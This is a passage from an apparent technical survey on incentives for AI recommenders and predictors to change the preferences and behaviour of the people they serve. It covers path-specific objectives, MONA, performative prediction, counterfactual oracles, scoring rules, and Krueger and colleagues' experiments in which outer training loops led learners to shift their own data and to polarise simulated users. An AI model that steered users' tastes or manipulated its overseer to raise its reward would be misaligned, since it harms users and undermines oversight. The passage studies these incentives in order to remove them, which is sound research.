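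Path-specific objectives generalise this idea. Farquhar and his co-authors divide the state of the world into a robust part, which the system may use as a means to its goal, and a delicate part, which it may not. A part is delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers cannot specify a suitable reward for it, for instance because there is no defensible way to rank political beliefs or because the law forbids the reward. It is manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily do harm.

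The designer also chooses a default action, which supplies the baseline. The system then scores each possible action by the return

*U*(*a*, π, *Z*(*ā*))

where *a* is the action under consideration, π is the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards, and *Z*(*ā*) is the course that the delicate state would take under the default action *ā*. The action can raise this return through the robust state or directly, but any gain that passes through the delicate state drops out.

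Let A be the default opening in the ten-round example, and let the user's taste be the delicate state. If later taste stays at what it would be under A, the two openings score as follows:

- A first: 0.6 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.0
- B first: 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.8

A program with this objective starts with A and has no incentive to shift the user's taste. Under the ordinary objective, B scored 2.5 points more than A, because it lost 0.2 in the first round but gained 2.7 through the change in taste. The path-specific objective counts only the 0.2 loss.

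The formal proof applies the graphical test to an altered diagram that omits the arrows through which present and future actions affect the delicate state. The objective is equivalent to an ordinary objective in that diagram. No directed path runs from the decision to the delicate state there, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on that state. The proof holds for any default action. If the default were B, A would score 0.6 + 8.1 = 8.7 and B would score 8.5, so the program would still open with A. The default does affect the choice among items whose value depends on taste, because the program chooses them for a user with the default taste, whether or not the real user has it.

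The path-specific objective differs from a reward for keeping preferences constant. In an example from the paper, an agent must carry out an errand before an ice cream melts, and a person blocks the short route. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective values the short route as if the person were still blocking it, so it expects no reward there and takes the long route. But if the person is already in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. Likewise, a recommender with this objective would adapt to a taste that its user had picked up from a friend, and would have no reason to reverse it.

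Another way to break the path is to shorten the system's horizon. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system on the immediate reward of each action plus a human overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. They prove that such a system has a control incentive on the current state and on the two rewards for the current step, but none on later states or rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates control incentives on all of these states and rewards.

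The estimate must not depend on what happened after the action. Suppose an overseer sees no merit in a taste for B and credits both openings with 5.4 points for the later rounds. A then scores 6.0 and B scores 5.8. If engineers replace the overseer with a model fitted to the engagement that followed each opening, that model credits B with 8.1, and the program opens with B again. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues similarly found in experiments that undesired multi-step strategies could return once the approval depended on outcomes. They add that their method removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model might still pursue such a strategy for another reason, such as a character its developers gave it. The system also keeps an incentive to influence the overseer.

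### What the guarantee depends on

All these proofs assume that the diagram is right. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in practice a learner lacks the full causal model and works from the assumptions in its diagram. Data may not reveal a mistake in those assumptions. Everitt and colleagues present two diagrams that imply the same observations under every policy, although only one contains the arrow from *X* to the utility and hence the incentive. For a recommender, this could happen if everyone who saw B acquired the new taste and nobody else did. The logs would fit two explanations equally well. In one, B changes people's taste and the taste raises clicks. In the other, B raises later clicks directly and the change in taste is incidental. Varying what the platform shows could not distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter would have to change people's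 taste by some other means.

Everitt and colleagues reply that many arrows follow from the designer's own choices. The reply works well for the redesign with a separate user model. The designer controls what enters the score, and breaking the path at one point is enough, so the proof does not require knowing how posts affect people. But the proof holds only while the user model stays frozen. If the company refits the model every month to its users' latest clicks, this month's posts change users' opinions, and those opinions affect next month's model. A training or selection process that counts next month's score then has a path through those opinions again.

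The guarantee for path-specific objectives also requires designers to separate preferences from the rest of the state. Farquhar and his co-authors treat users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as robust in their simulated recommender, because they think it fair to win loyalty by serving people well. A system with this objective therefore keeps its full incentive to increase loyalty. On a real platform, loyalty might include compulsive use, which many people would want to protect users from. If designers protect a user's interest in politics but forget the user's distrust of newspapers, the system also keeps whatever incentive it had to increase that distrust. The paper lists the choice of what counts as delicate among its unsolved problems and calls it a complicated ethical decision.

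Calculating the objective is also difficult, because experiments cannot reveal path-specific effects that extend beyond one time step. Suppose showing B also makes the user open the app more often. This habit directly increases later clicks, and the objective should count those clicks. The habit also exposes the user to more items, which changes their taste, and the objective should leave out the clicks gained that way. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to observe a person with the habit that B produces and the taste that A would have produced. Random assignment shows B to some people and A to others, but no one in either group has that combination. The paper cites a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that makes this obstacle precise.

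In a simulator, a programmer can set the habit and the taste separately. The paper therefore proposes computing the objective in simulation, and offers three ways to estimate the delicate state under the default. Designers can simulate how preferences would develop under a policy they trust, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or keep preferences at their initial values. None of these estimates may depend on the system's own action, since that would restore the path. The proof still holds if an estimate is inaccurate, but the system will then choose items to suit preferences the user does not have. How well anyone can simulate real users' preferences is a separate empirical question.

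Even with a correct diagram and a perfect simulator, the proof shows only that the system has no incentive to change the delicate state. For the system to be safe, that state must also be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives careless handling. It suggests, without proof, that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. It adds that stability seems hard to prove for any system, though one bad example can refute it. In the paper's own simulation, users' preferences were not stable, since they kept drifting after the incentive was removed.

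A third item in the ten-round example, C, earns 0.7 in the first round but bores the user so much that each later round earns only 0.3. An ordinary ten-round objective rejects C because its total is only 0.7 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.4. The path-specific objective leaves out the damage to the user's taste and scores C at 0.7 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.1, above the 6.0 for A. The program therefore shows C and damages the user's taste, though it has no incentive to do so. Removing the incentive to influence preferences also removes any incentive to avoid harming them. The paper describes a more worrying possibility, in which the content a user currently finds most interesting also radicalises them.

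A path-specific objective does not prevent preferences from changing. However, a system that treated all tastes as delicate would have no reason to help users who want to change their tastes, such as the person Ashton and Franklin describe who hates mushrooms.

### Finding incentives in trained systems

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that analysts often assume a causal diagram with little justification, and proposes inferring it from experiments instead. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. An experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to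 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse switches to the left, its choice depended on where the cheese was likely to be. The paper's algorithms use many such changes to identify which nodes are decisions and which are the utilities those decisions serve, and the paper proves the algorithms correct under stated assumptions.

In most cases the experimenter has to retrain the system after each change. A trained policy that no longer learns will behave as before even if its actions have new consequences, so Kenton and colleagues generally do not count it as an agent, though they do count the training process that produced it. In the ten-round example, a tester who blocked B's effect on taste without retraining the program would learn nothing, because it would still open with B. Retraining software is practical, but nobody can switch off the effect of posts on real people's opinions,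 so for a recommender this experiment also needs simulated users.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a related test for intention. A system intends an outcome of its action if another action would be at least as good were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If opening with A were also certain to shift the user's taste, A would earn 0.6 + 8.1 = 8.7, more than the 8.5 for B. The program would then lose its reason to show B, so it intended the shift. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive.

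They also give an example of a recommender with two equally good policies, one that always matches the user's preference for comedy or drama and one that always shows addictive content. Both secure the viewing time that the system maximises, so analysing the objective cannot predict which one training will find. Behaviour could distinguish them. If the user became immune to addictive content, the addictive policy would gain no viewing time, while the matching policy would gain as much as before. This test agrees with their definition of intention only if the system is optimal across the relevant changes in its environment and adapts only to gain utility. Otherwise, a recommender that fails to adapt may simply have learned badly.

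Language models are easier to test in this way because a tester can change the prompt instead of retraining the model. In an example from *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), a user reports a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If the model gives different advice once the user says that an ambulance is on its way, the test classifies the call as an outcome the model intended. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) use a similar comparison to correct a model's answers. They compute what the model would report without pressure from the user and hold its actual report to that, while still allowing real evidence to change the answer. The method resembles a path-specific objective with a neutral context as the default. It avoids the problem of identification because a tester can run the same model in both contexts, whereas nobody can show the same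 person A and B from the same starting point. But Yang and Yeung study whether models report honestly, so their results do not show whether a model has an incentive to change what its users want.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on what a tester can predict about a system by only watching it. The system has learned exactly what its decisions do in its training environment, and the tester must predict what it would decide if something in that environment changed. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and a second drug then fixes the patients' blood pressure. Two models of the world fit all the records equally well. After the change, the treatments earn 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, but 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so an observer cannot tell which treatment the system would choose.

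Another question of the same type is whether a recommender would still show B if the user's taste could not change. Bellot and colleagues also prove when records are enough to rule out a decision. Records are more likely to be enough if the changed condition was already common in the training environment. Logs that included many users whose taste never responded to B might therefore answer the question for some recommenders.

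Another approach is to propose a goal and measure how well it predicts a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this by comparing the system with policies that reach various levels of success at the goal and are otherwise as random as possible, so that a mediocre performer can still count as pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective, because it measures only how well a system fits the formal model that somebody chose for it. One of their objections is that behaviour may fit a broad goal and a more specific one equally well, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. In the ten-round example, "earn the most clicks" and "give the user a taste for B" both predict that the program will open with B. This makes a single score hard to interpret, but a tester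 could still tell these two goals apart by retraining the program with a user whose taste B cannot change.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the standard diagrams contain only one decision-maker. A user who deliberately skips posts to train her feed is a second decision-maker. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes diagrams that represent several agents who respond to one another, but Rajcic and Søgaard report that the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An analyst who draws this user as a chance node assumes that she follows a fixed rule when she clicks. She may change her rule if the platform changes how it selects posts, and the diagram has no arrow to represent that change.

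## Predictions that change what they predict

Even a system that only makes predictions, and doesn't choose what people see, can be rewarded for changing their preferences. People can respond to a prediction, and its accuracy then depends partly on their response. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* examines this problem in medicine, where researchers have proposed models that predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. Training rewards such a model for accuracy, which improves if the prediction moves towards the patient's preference or if the preference moves towards the prediction. The preference can move when predictions reach patients, because simply telling people that they prefer something makes them somewhat more likely to prefer it.

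Sharadin accepts that a model may shift patients' preferences as a side effect, but wants assurance, before any research involving patients, that it has no incentive to do so. Sharadin also writes that machine-learning research contains no proposal for identifying the conditions under which a model lacks this incentive. This is too strong as a claim about theory, because causal diagrams supply such conditions, and so does a 2017 design that this section describes. Training once on stored answers creates no such incentive, but one can arise when a hospital compares models by their accuracy on patients who saw the predictions.

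### Stable and optimal predictors

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some forecast will still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so a continuous curve of outcome against forecast must somewhere meet the line where the two are equal.

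Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine-learning theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their framework, a list of numbers θ specifies a model, and a distribution map *D*(θ) gives the distribution of the data that people produce once that model is in use. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's error on a data point *z*, its performative risk is

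PR(θ) = E<sub>*z*∼*D*(θ)</sub> ℓ(*z*; θ)

The model appears twice in this formula because it determines both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have lower error on the data that this model produces.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. A platform forecasts the probability *p* that a user will click on a political video. Without any forecast, the user would click 70% of the time. A higher forecast leads the platform to show more such videos, which makes the user more interested, so the probability of a click is 0.6 + 0.2*p*. The expected squared error of the forecast is therefore 0.6 − *p* + 0.6*p*².

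| Forecast | Clicks that follow | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (true before launch) | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is almost seven points too high, but it has the lowest expected error because it makes the user's clicks more consistent and therefore easier to predict. So performative optimality, unlike performative stability, rewards steering people.

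Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish the two sources of accuracy. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means moving people to where the error is lower. Suppose the platform raises its prediction from 75% to 83.3%. If the user did not respond, the error would rise by 0.0069. The user's response lowers it by 0.0111, so the error falls by 0.0042 overall, which is the platform's present incentive to steer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering to "performative power", a measure of how far a platform can move its participants.

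The two properties also differ in how easily anyone can check them. To check stability, an engineer collects current data, fits a new model and sees whether it does better than the old one. To calculate the gain from steering, the engineer needs to know how the user would respond to a forecast that the platform has never made. Perdomo and colleagues prove a result that could help. Under certain conditions on the error function, stable and optimal models lie no further apart than

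2*L*ε/γ

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change of model, *L* how fast the error changes with the data, and γ how sharply the error curves around its minimum. An assessor who knew that users respond weakly could therefore conclude that the optimal model is close to the stable one. But ε is a fact about people, and only an experiment or an assumption can supply it.

### What retraining does

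Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. In the example, engineers start with a forecast of 70%, which was correct before launch. The user then clicks 74% of the time, so the engineers retrain the model to forecast 74%. Clicks rise to 74.8%, then to 74.96%, and the process settles at 75%. Each round treats the latest clicks as fixed, so it never rewards an exaggerated forecast. The incentive to steer is therefore present but hidden. An outer loop that compared the 75% and 83.3% forecasts on different users would reveal it. Krueger and colleagues also built a small test for this effect, using a pure prediction task.

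Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the error function is smooth and curved enough and people respond weakly enough to the predictions. They also give an example in which it never converges. If an event is certain when the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0. Real responses can also change abruptly at a threshold, as when schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

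Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the restrictions on how people respond. They consider "no-regret" algorithms, whose average error approaches that of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. Suppose a company runs such an algorithm for many rounds, keeps every model, and picks one at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is approximately stable however people respond, and that the approximation improves with more rounds. In the alternating case, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round produces forecasts that approach one half, and their mixture is nearly stable. The result also covers people who respond to the whole history of models, which matters for tastes that build up over time.

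Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This is reassuring about the model, which stops needing changes, but it doesn't limit how much people change before then. In the example, retraining reached a stable point after raising the user's clicks from 70% to 75%.

The data at a stable point would not reveal this influence either. The platform forecasts 75% and the user clicks 75% of the time, just as if the platform had predicted the user's behavior accurately without changing it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that, however forecasts affect outcomes, an efficient algorithm can find a predictor that passes a large set of tests comparing the two. When outcomes are yes or no, passing suitable tests of this kind implies stability.

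Such a predictor can still be as inaccurate as possible. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. A predictor that switches at random between 50% and slightly more passes the tests almost perfectly, with an expected squared error of about 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% makes the outcome nearly certain and cuts the error to 0.01. Perdomo treats this as a reason to steer outcomes, since people make predictions about health or poverty to improve them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) likewise notes that the purpose of predicting an illness may be to prevent it. For a recommender that predicts tastes, however, the same arithmetic means a large reward for pushing people to either extreme.

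An outcome can also have several stable points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Under the paper's formula, retraining from 50% settles at 10%, and retraining from 70% settles at 90%. Neither process has an incentive to cause a run, but the starting point determines whether one is likely.

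The 2020 framework also cannot define the effect of deploying a model, because it does not consider the case in which nobody deploys one, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out. In the example, the 70% figure had to come from outside the theory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as future work the question of exactly how existing methods reach their stable or optimal results, which a low error alone does not answer.

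### Scoring only the predictions that nobody sees

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that removes the reward for steering. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, their "counterfactual oracle" has its answer hidden from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

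*R* = *I*<sub>*E*</sub> *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>*E*</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a score that is highest, on average, when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Since nobody reads an answer that counts, no answer can raise the reward by influencing people. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. Only the second affects the reward.

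In the click example, this system learns to forecast 70%. When the platform uses that forecast, the user clicks 74% of the time. The forecast still changes the user's interests, and it is wrong whenever anyone uses it. Armstrong and O'Rorke observed the same inaccuracy in a simulation. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where a published prediction partly fulfilled itself. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

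The guarantee requires an automatic scorer that cannot be manipulated and outcomes that it can measure when nobody has acted on the answer. For example, doctors who ask whether a treatment will work must be willing to try it even if the prediction is erased before they read it. They also must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting what happens when people read the second one's answer.

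Hiding a forecast is more complicated in a recommender, because its forecasts determine what people see. The platform would have to choose items by some other rule, such as at random, and then score the forecast on the user's response. Users would get worse selections during those sessions, and the system could learn only from them. If the platform hid 1% of a million daily forecasts, it could train on 10,000 a day.

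Earlier influence can also affect a hidden forecast. A user who sees the recommender's selections on Monday may bring a changed taste to a hidden session on Tuesday. The original design avoids rewarding this because each oracle shuts down after its question. But an outer loop that compares versions over several weeks would restore the incentive, unless the company scores those versions on a group of users who never receive the system's selections. That group would also supply the missing baseline. 70% of forecasts about its members end in clicks, against 74% for everyone else, so deployment raises the rate by four percentage points.

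In a deployed product, an auditor with access to the code and logs could check much of this, but outsiders could not. The auditor could see whether the platform hid forecasts at random, whether only hidden forecasts entered training, and how the company chose between versions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so the platform doesn't have to hide forecasts from users. But someone must then establish that the model correctly predicts what users do without the system, and the obvious way to do that is to hide forecasts in some real sessions.

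### Scoring rules for forecasts that influence outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a better score could make an influential predictor honest even when everyone sees its forecasts. A forecast is honest in this sense if it equals the probability that results from making it, as 75% does in the click example. The researchers start from proper scoring rules, such as one based on squared error, which give a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its true probabilities. That guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They prove that when it does, every strictly proper rule rewards a dishonest forecast in some cases, and under fairly mild assumptions the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never honest.

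They also limit the size of the error. For squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best forecast and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the click example, this limit is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, which equals the gap between 83.3% and 76.7%. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

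For two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can use a different scoring rule to make the gap as small as they like. Under this rule, the penalty for a small error grows exponentially with the forecast. In the click example, a suitable version moves the best forecast to 76.25%, after which the user clicks 75.25% of the time. But it penalizes a small error near 75% about 150 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. If the influence were 0.8 instead of 0.2, an equally small gap would require a ratio of about 485 million. A model trained with such a rule might predict badly wherever the penalties are small, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has a similar defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

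Even a perfect rule of this kind would make the predictor honest without removing its incentive to influence the outcome. When several forecasts would come true if made, the score still favours one of them. In the bank example, the exponential rule gives the highest honest forecast the best score, so the predictor has an incentive to bring about a run and forecast it accurately. The designer could reverse the rule to favour 10%, because everyone agrees that a bank run is bad, but people don't agree on how interested a user should be in politics. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that, ideally, a predictor would not consider how to influence the world. They suggest objectives that hold the outcome fixed while the predictor chooses its forecast, as retraining does. These lead to honest forecasts without rewarding one stable point over another, though the starting point may still determine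 where people end up.

An auditor could read the scoring rule in a company's code. The limit on influence is harder to verify because it describes how strongly users would respond to any forecast, including ones the platform has never made. If users respond more strongly than the designer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the software hasn't changed.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition between several predictors, with scores that sum to zero. A decision-maker asks them what would follow from each possible action, then chooses one. Competition might help in the click example. Suppose the platform acts on one predictor's forecast of 83.3%, so the user clicks 76.7% of the time. A rival that forecast 76.7% would win, and making the user easier to predict would have helped the rival as well. This assumes that the rival knows how the user will respond and that the two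 do not collude. An older remedy for a single predictor is to choose every action with some probability, however harmful it is. On a recommender, that would mean sometimes showing people items that the platform has good reason to withhold.

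## Tests of learning algorithms in artificial environments

Causal diagrams and scoring rules describe what the best program for a given objective would do. Training may produce a different program, and the result can depend on details that no diagram of the objective contains, such as how many copies of the program a company trains at once. Krueger and colleagues therefore ran learning algorithms in artificial environments to see whether they learned to change their own inputs.

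Krueger and colleagues test learning algorithms in simple artificial environments they call unit tests, after the software engineering term for a test of one small part of a program. In these environments, a learner can improve its score in the intended way or by changing the data it will face next, and it fails the test to the extent that it changes the data. A learner may not pursue an incentive that is revealed to it, so the environments are simple enough that it will almost certainly pursue any revealed incentive.

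### The two unit tests

The supervised-learning test is a prediction task with no inputs. In each round the learner predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. The second number has a variance of 1. The first normally varies too, but it is zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. The score is the squared error, so the intended solution is to predict zero for both.

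Suppose the first number normally also has a variance of 1. A learner that predicts zero for both then has an expected error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just above 0.5 for the second number adds 0.5² = 0.25 to its error on that number but eliminates its error on the first, so its expected error is 0 + 1.25 = 1.25. This strategy increases the error in the current round and reduces it in the next, so an algorithm that only reduces the current error should never learn it.

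The reinforcement-learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the test, a program plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

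Defecting adds 0.5 to the reward in the current round and subtracts 1 from the reward in the next. A program that always cooperates therefore receives 0 per round, and one that always defects receives −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, so the program should defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperating fails the test because it gives up reward now to improve the next round, as a recommender does when it shows item B to shift a user's taste. They also varied how much immediate reward the program gives up by cooperating. If it gives up none, it may cooperate by chance, which provides a baseline for judging how much of the cooperation in the main test is systematic.

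### How selection reveals the incentive

Learning algorithms with no outer loop almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. This method trains many programs in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies what a program has learned as well as its settings, it can directly spread a tendency to shift the data.

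With this outer loop, large populations often failed both tests, although the score and each program's own training had not changed. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the reinforcement-learning test. As they expected, failure was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative program. It was also more common with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy such a program.

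They propose two mechanisms. One is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale than the programs it selects. If it compares programs after ten rounds, a program that cooperated in the ninth round gets a higher reward in the tenth. To isolate this mechanism, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the programs to maximise their total reward over the last *T* rounds. Cooperation appeared only when *T* was greater than 1.

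Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected after every single round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a program's current policy and its previous choice. A program that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated last time as well, and so it starts the round in a better position. If it cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, the payoffs give it an average reward of

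*p* − 0.5*p* − 0.5 = 0.5*p* − 0.5

per round. A program that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Within any round, each program would still gain 0.5 by defecting. But the outer loop compares whole programs, and the more cooperative program usually scores higher.

Defectors can spread briefly. Krueger and colleagues consider five programs that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. The payoffs imply that two rounds later both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop starts to replace the defectors.

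Correlation between a learner's successive choices can make it fail even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight and had the program act at random 10% of the time. If its previous choices had been evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so it would learn to defect. But the program tends to repeat its last choice, so it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In three of five runs, the two estimates stayed close and the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

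In the full set of 30 runs, which includes those five, Q-learning failed 10 times. The failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. But they occurred only when the program began with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and its first round always treated the previous choice as cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that giving future rewards no weight doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often the problem would arise in practice.

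### A simulated news recommender

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues built a simulation closer to a recommender, a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, and types that are more loyal to the service appear more often. A small neural network predicts which article the user will choose and uses its prediction to pick the top article.

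Two rules then change the users. A user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article's topic always rises slightly. The first rule represents people's tendency to stay with services that suit them. The second represents the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 recommenders. In population-based training, an outer loop selected among them by accuracy every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the user base and the users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, most runs had lost nearly all their variety and a single type of user dominated the service.

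The users in this environment change because its designers wrote rules that change them, so the experiment can show only that an outer loop increases the change. Even that is hard to show, because an accurate recommender shifts users' interests faster even when it has no incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop shifted interests less than those without it. Above 60%, they shifted interests more, which Krueger and colleagues interpret as a sign that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

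In this comparison, some of the extra shift at a given accuracy could reflect elapsed time rather than incentive. The figures average over all time steps, and shifts accumulate. Recommenders with the outer loop become accurate sooner, so they may spend more of each run at high accuracy while their users continue to change. The pattern also appeared only when the service started with a roughly even mix of user types and when loyalty changed faster than interests. The unit tests provide clearer evidence that an outer loop can reveal an incentive, because shifting the data there obviously worsens immediate performance, so a myopic learner would avoid it.

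### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that made a sacrifice to improve its environment therefore left the benefit to the next learner to arrive.

In the ten-round example, suppose twenty programs rotate among twenty users. A program that shows B earns 0.4 and moves to another user, and its successor earns 0.9 from the changed user. The program that changed the user's taste has a worse record than its rivals, so the outer loop does not favor it. This requires more copies of the environment than steps between selections. Otherwise, before the next comparison, a program could return to a user it had changed.

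Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of plain learners in the reinforcement-learning test and had a similar effect in the supervised one. It also kept Q-learning from cooperating more than half the time in any run. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, in which programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment during training, failed in the news simulation. Combined with population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed, and without population-based training it mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues explain that the same behaviour is best in every copy of a unit test, whereas each group of users in the news simulation develops its own interests, so a recommender that has adapted to one group may serve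 the next badly.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested context swapping in the same simulation, with 100 random seeds, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. At first, context swapping slowed learning, and users' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, much as training on varied data can, and interests drifted further than they had without it. The method would therefore have looked successful in a shorter trial. Farquhar et al. also point out that context swapping only weakens the incentive, because each recommender eventually returns to users it has influenced before.

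### Removing the incentive in the same simulation

To test their own method, Farquhar and his co-authors changed the score that population-based training uses to select recommenders. The new, path-specific score was calculated as if users' interests followed a baseline course. They tried the paper's three ways of setting that course: keeping interests as they were at the start, applying a simple rule (each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular), and using the interests that would result from a trusted policy (random recommendations).

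All three baselines reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary population-based training, and the random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and the calculation added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty, which the method does not protect, changed as fast as before.

Users' interests drifted even under a policy that recommended articles at random, which learned nothing and so could not pursue any incentive. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to attribute all the drift under an ordinary recommender to an incentive. Comparing that recommender with the random policy would not isolate the incentive's effect either, because the two also differ in accuracy. A better estimate comes from comparing two recommenders of similar accuracy, one selected by the ordinary score and the other by the path-specific score. In this simulation,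 the difference in drift between them is the amount that removing the incentive prevents.

### Learning to polarise simulated users

Designers want the learner in the unit tests to ignore the future, but they want reinforcement-learning recommenders to consider it. These recommenders may therefore have an incentive from the start to change their users. The simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* tests whether a standard algorithm will act on that incentive.

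The program recommends 30 political articles to a simulated user, one at a time, and gets one point per click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each user has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user starts with a probability of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. The population also includes a "moderate left" user, a centrist and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. The program's only inputs are the number of articles it has recommended from each source and the number of clicks they received.

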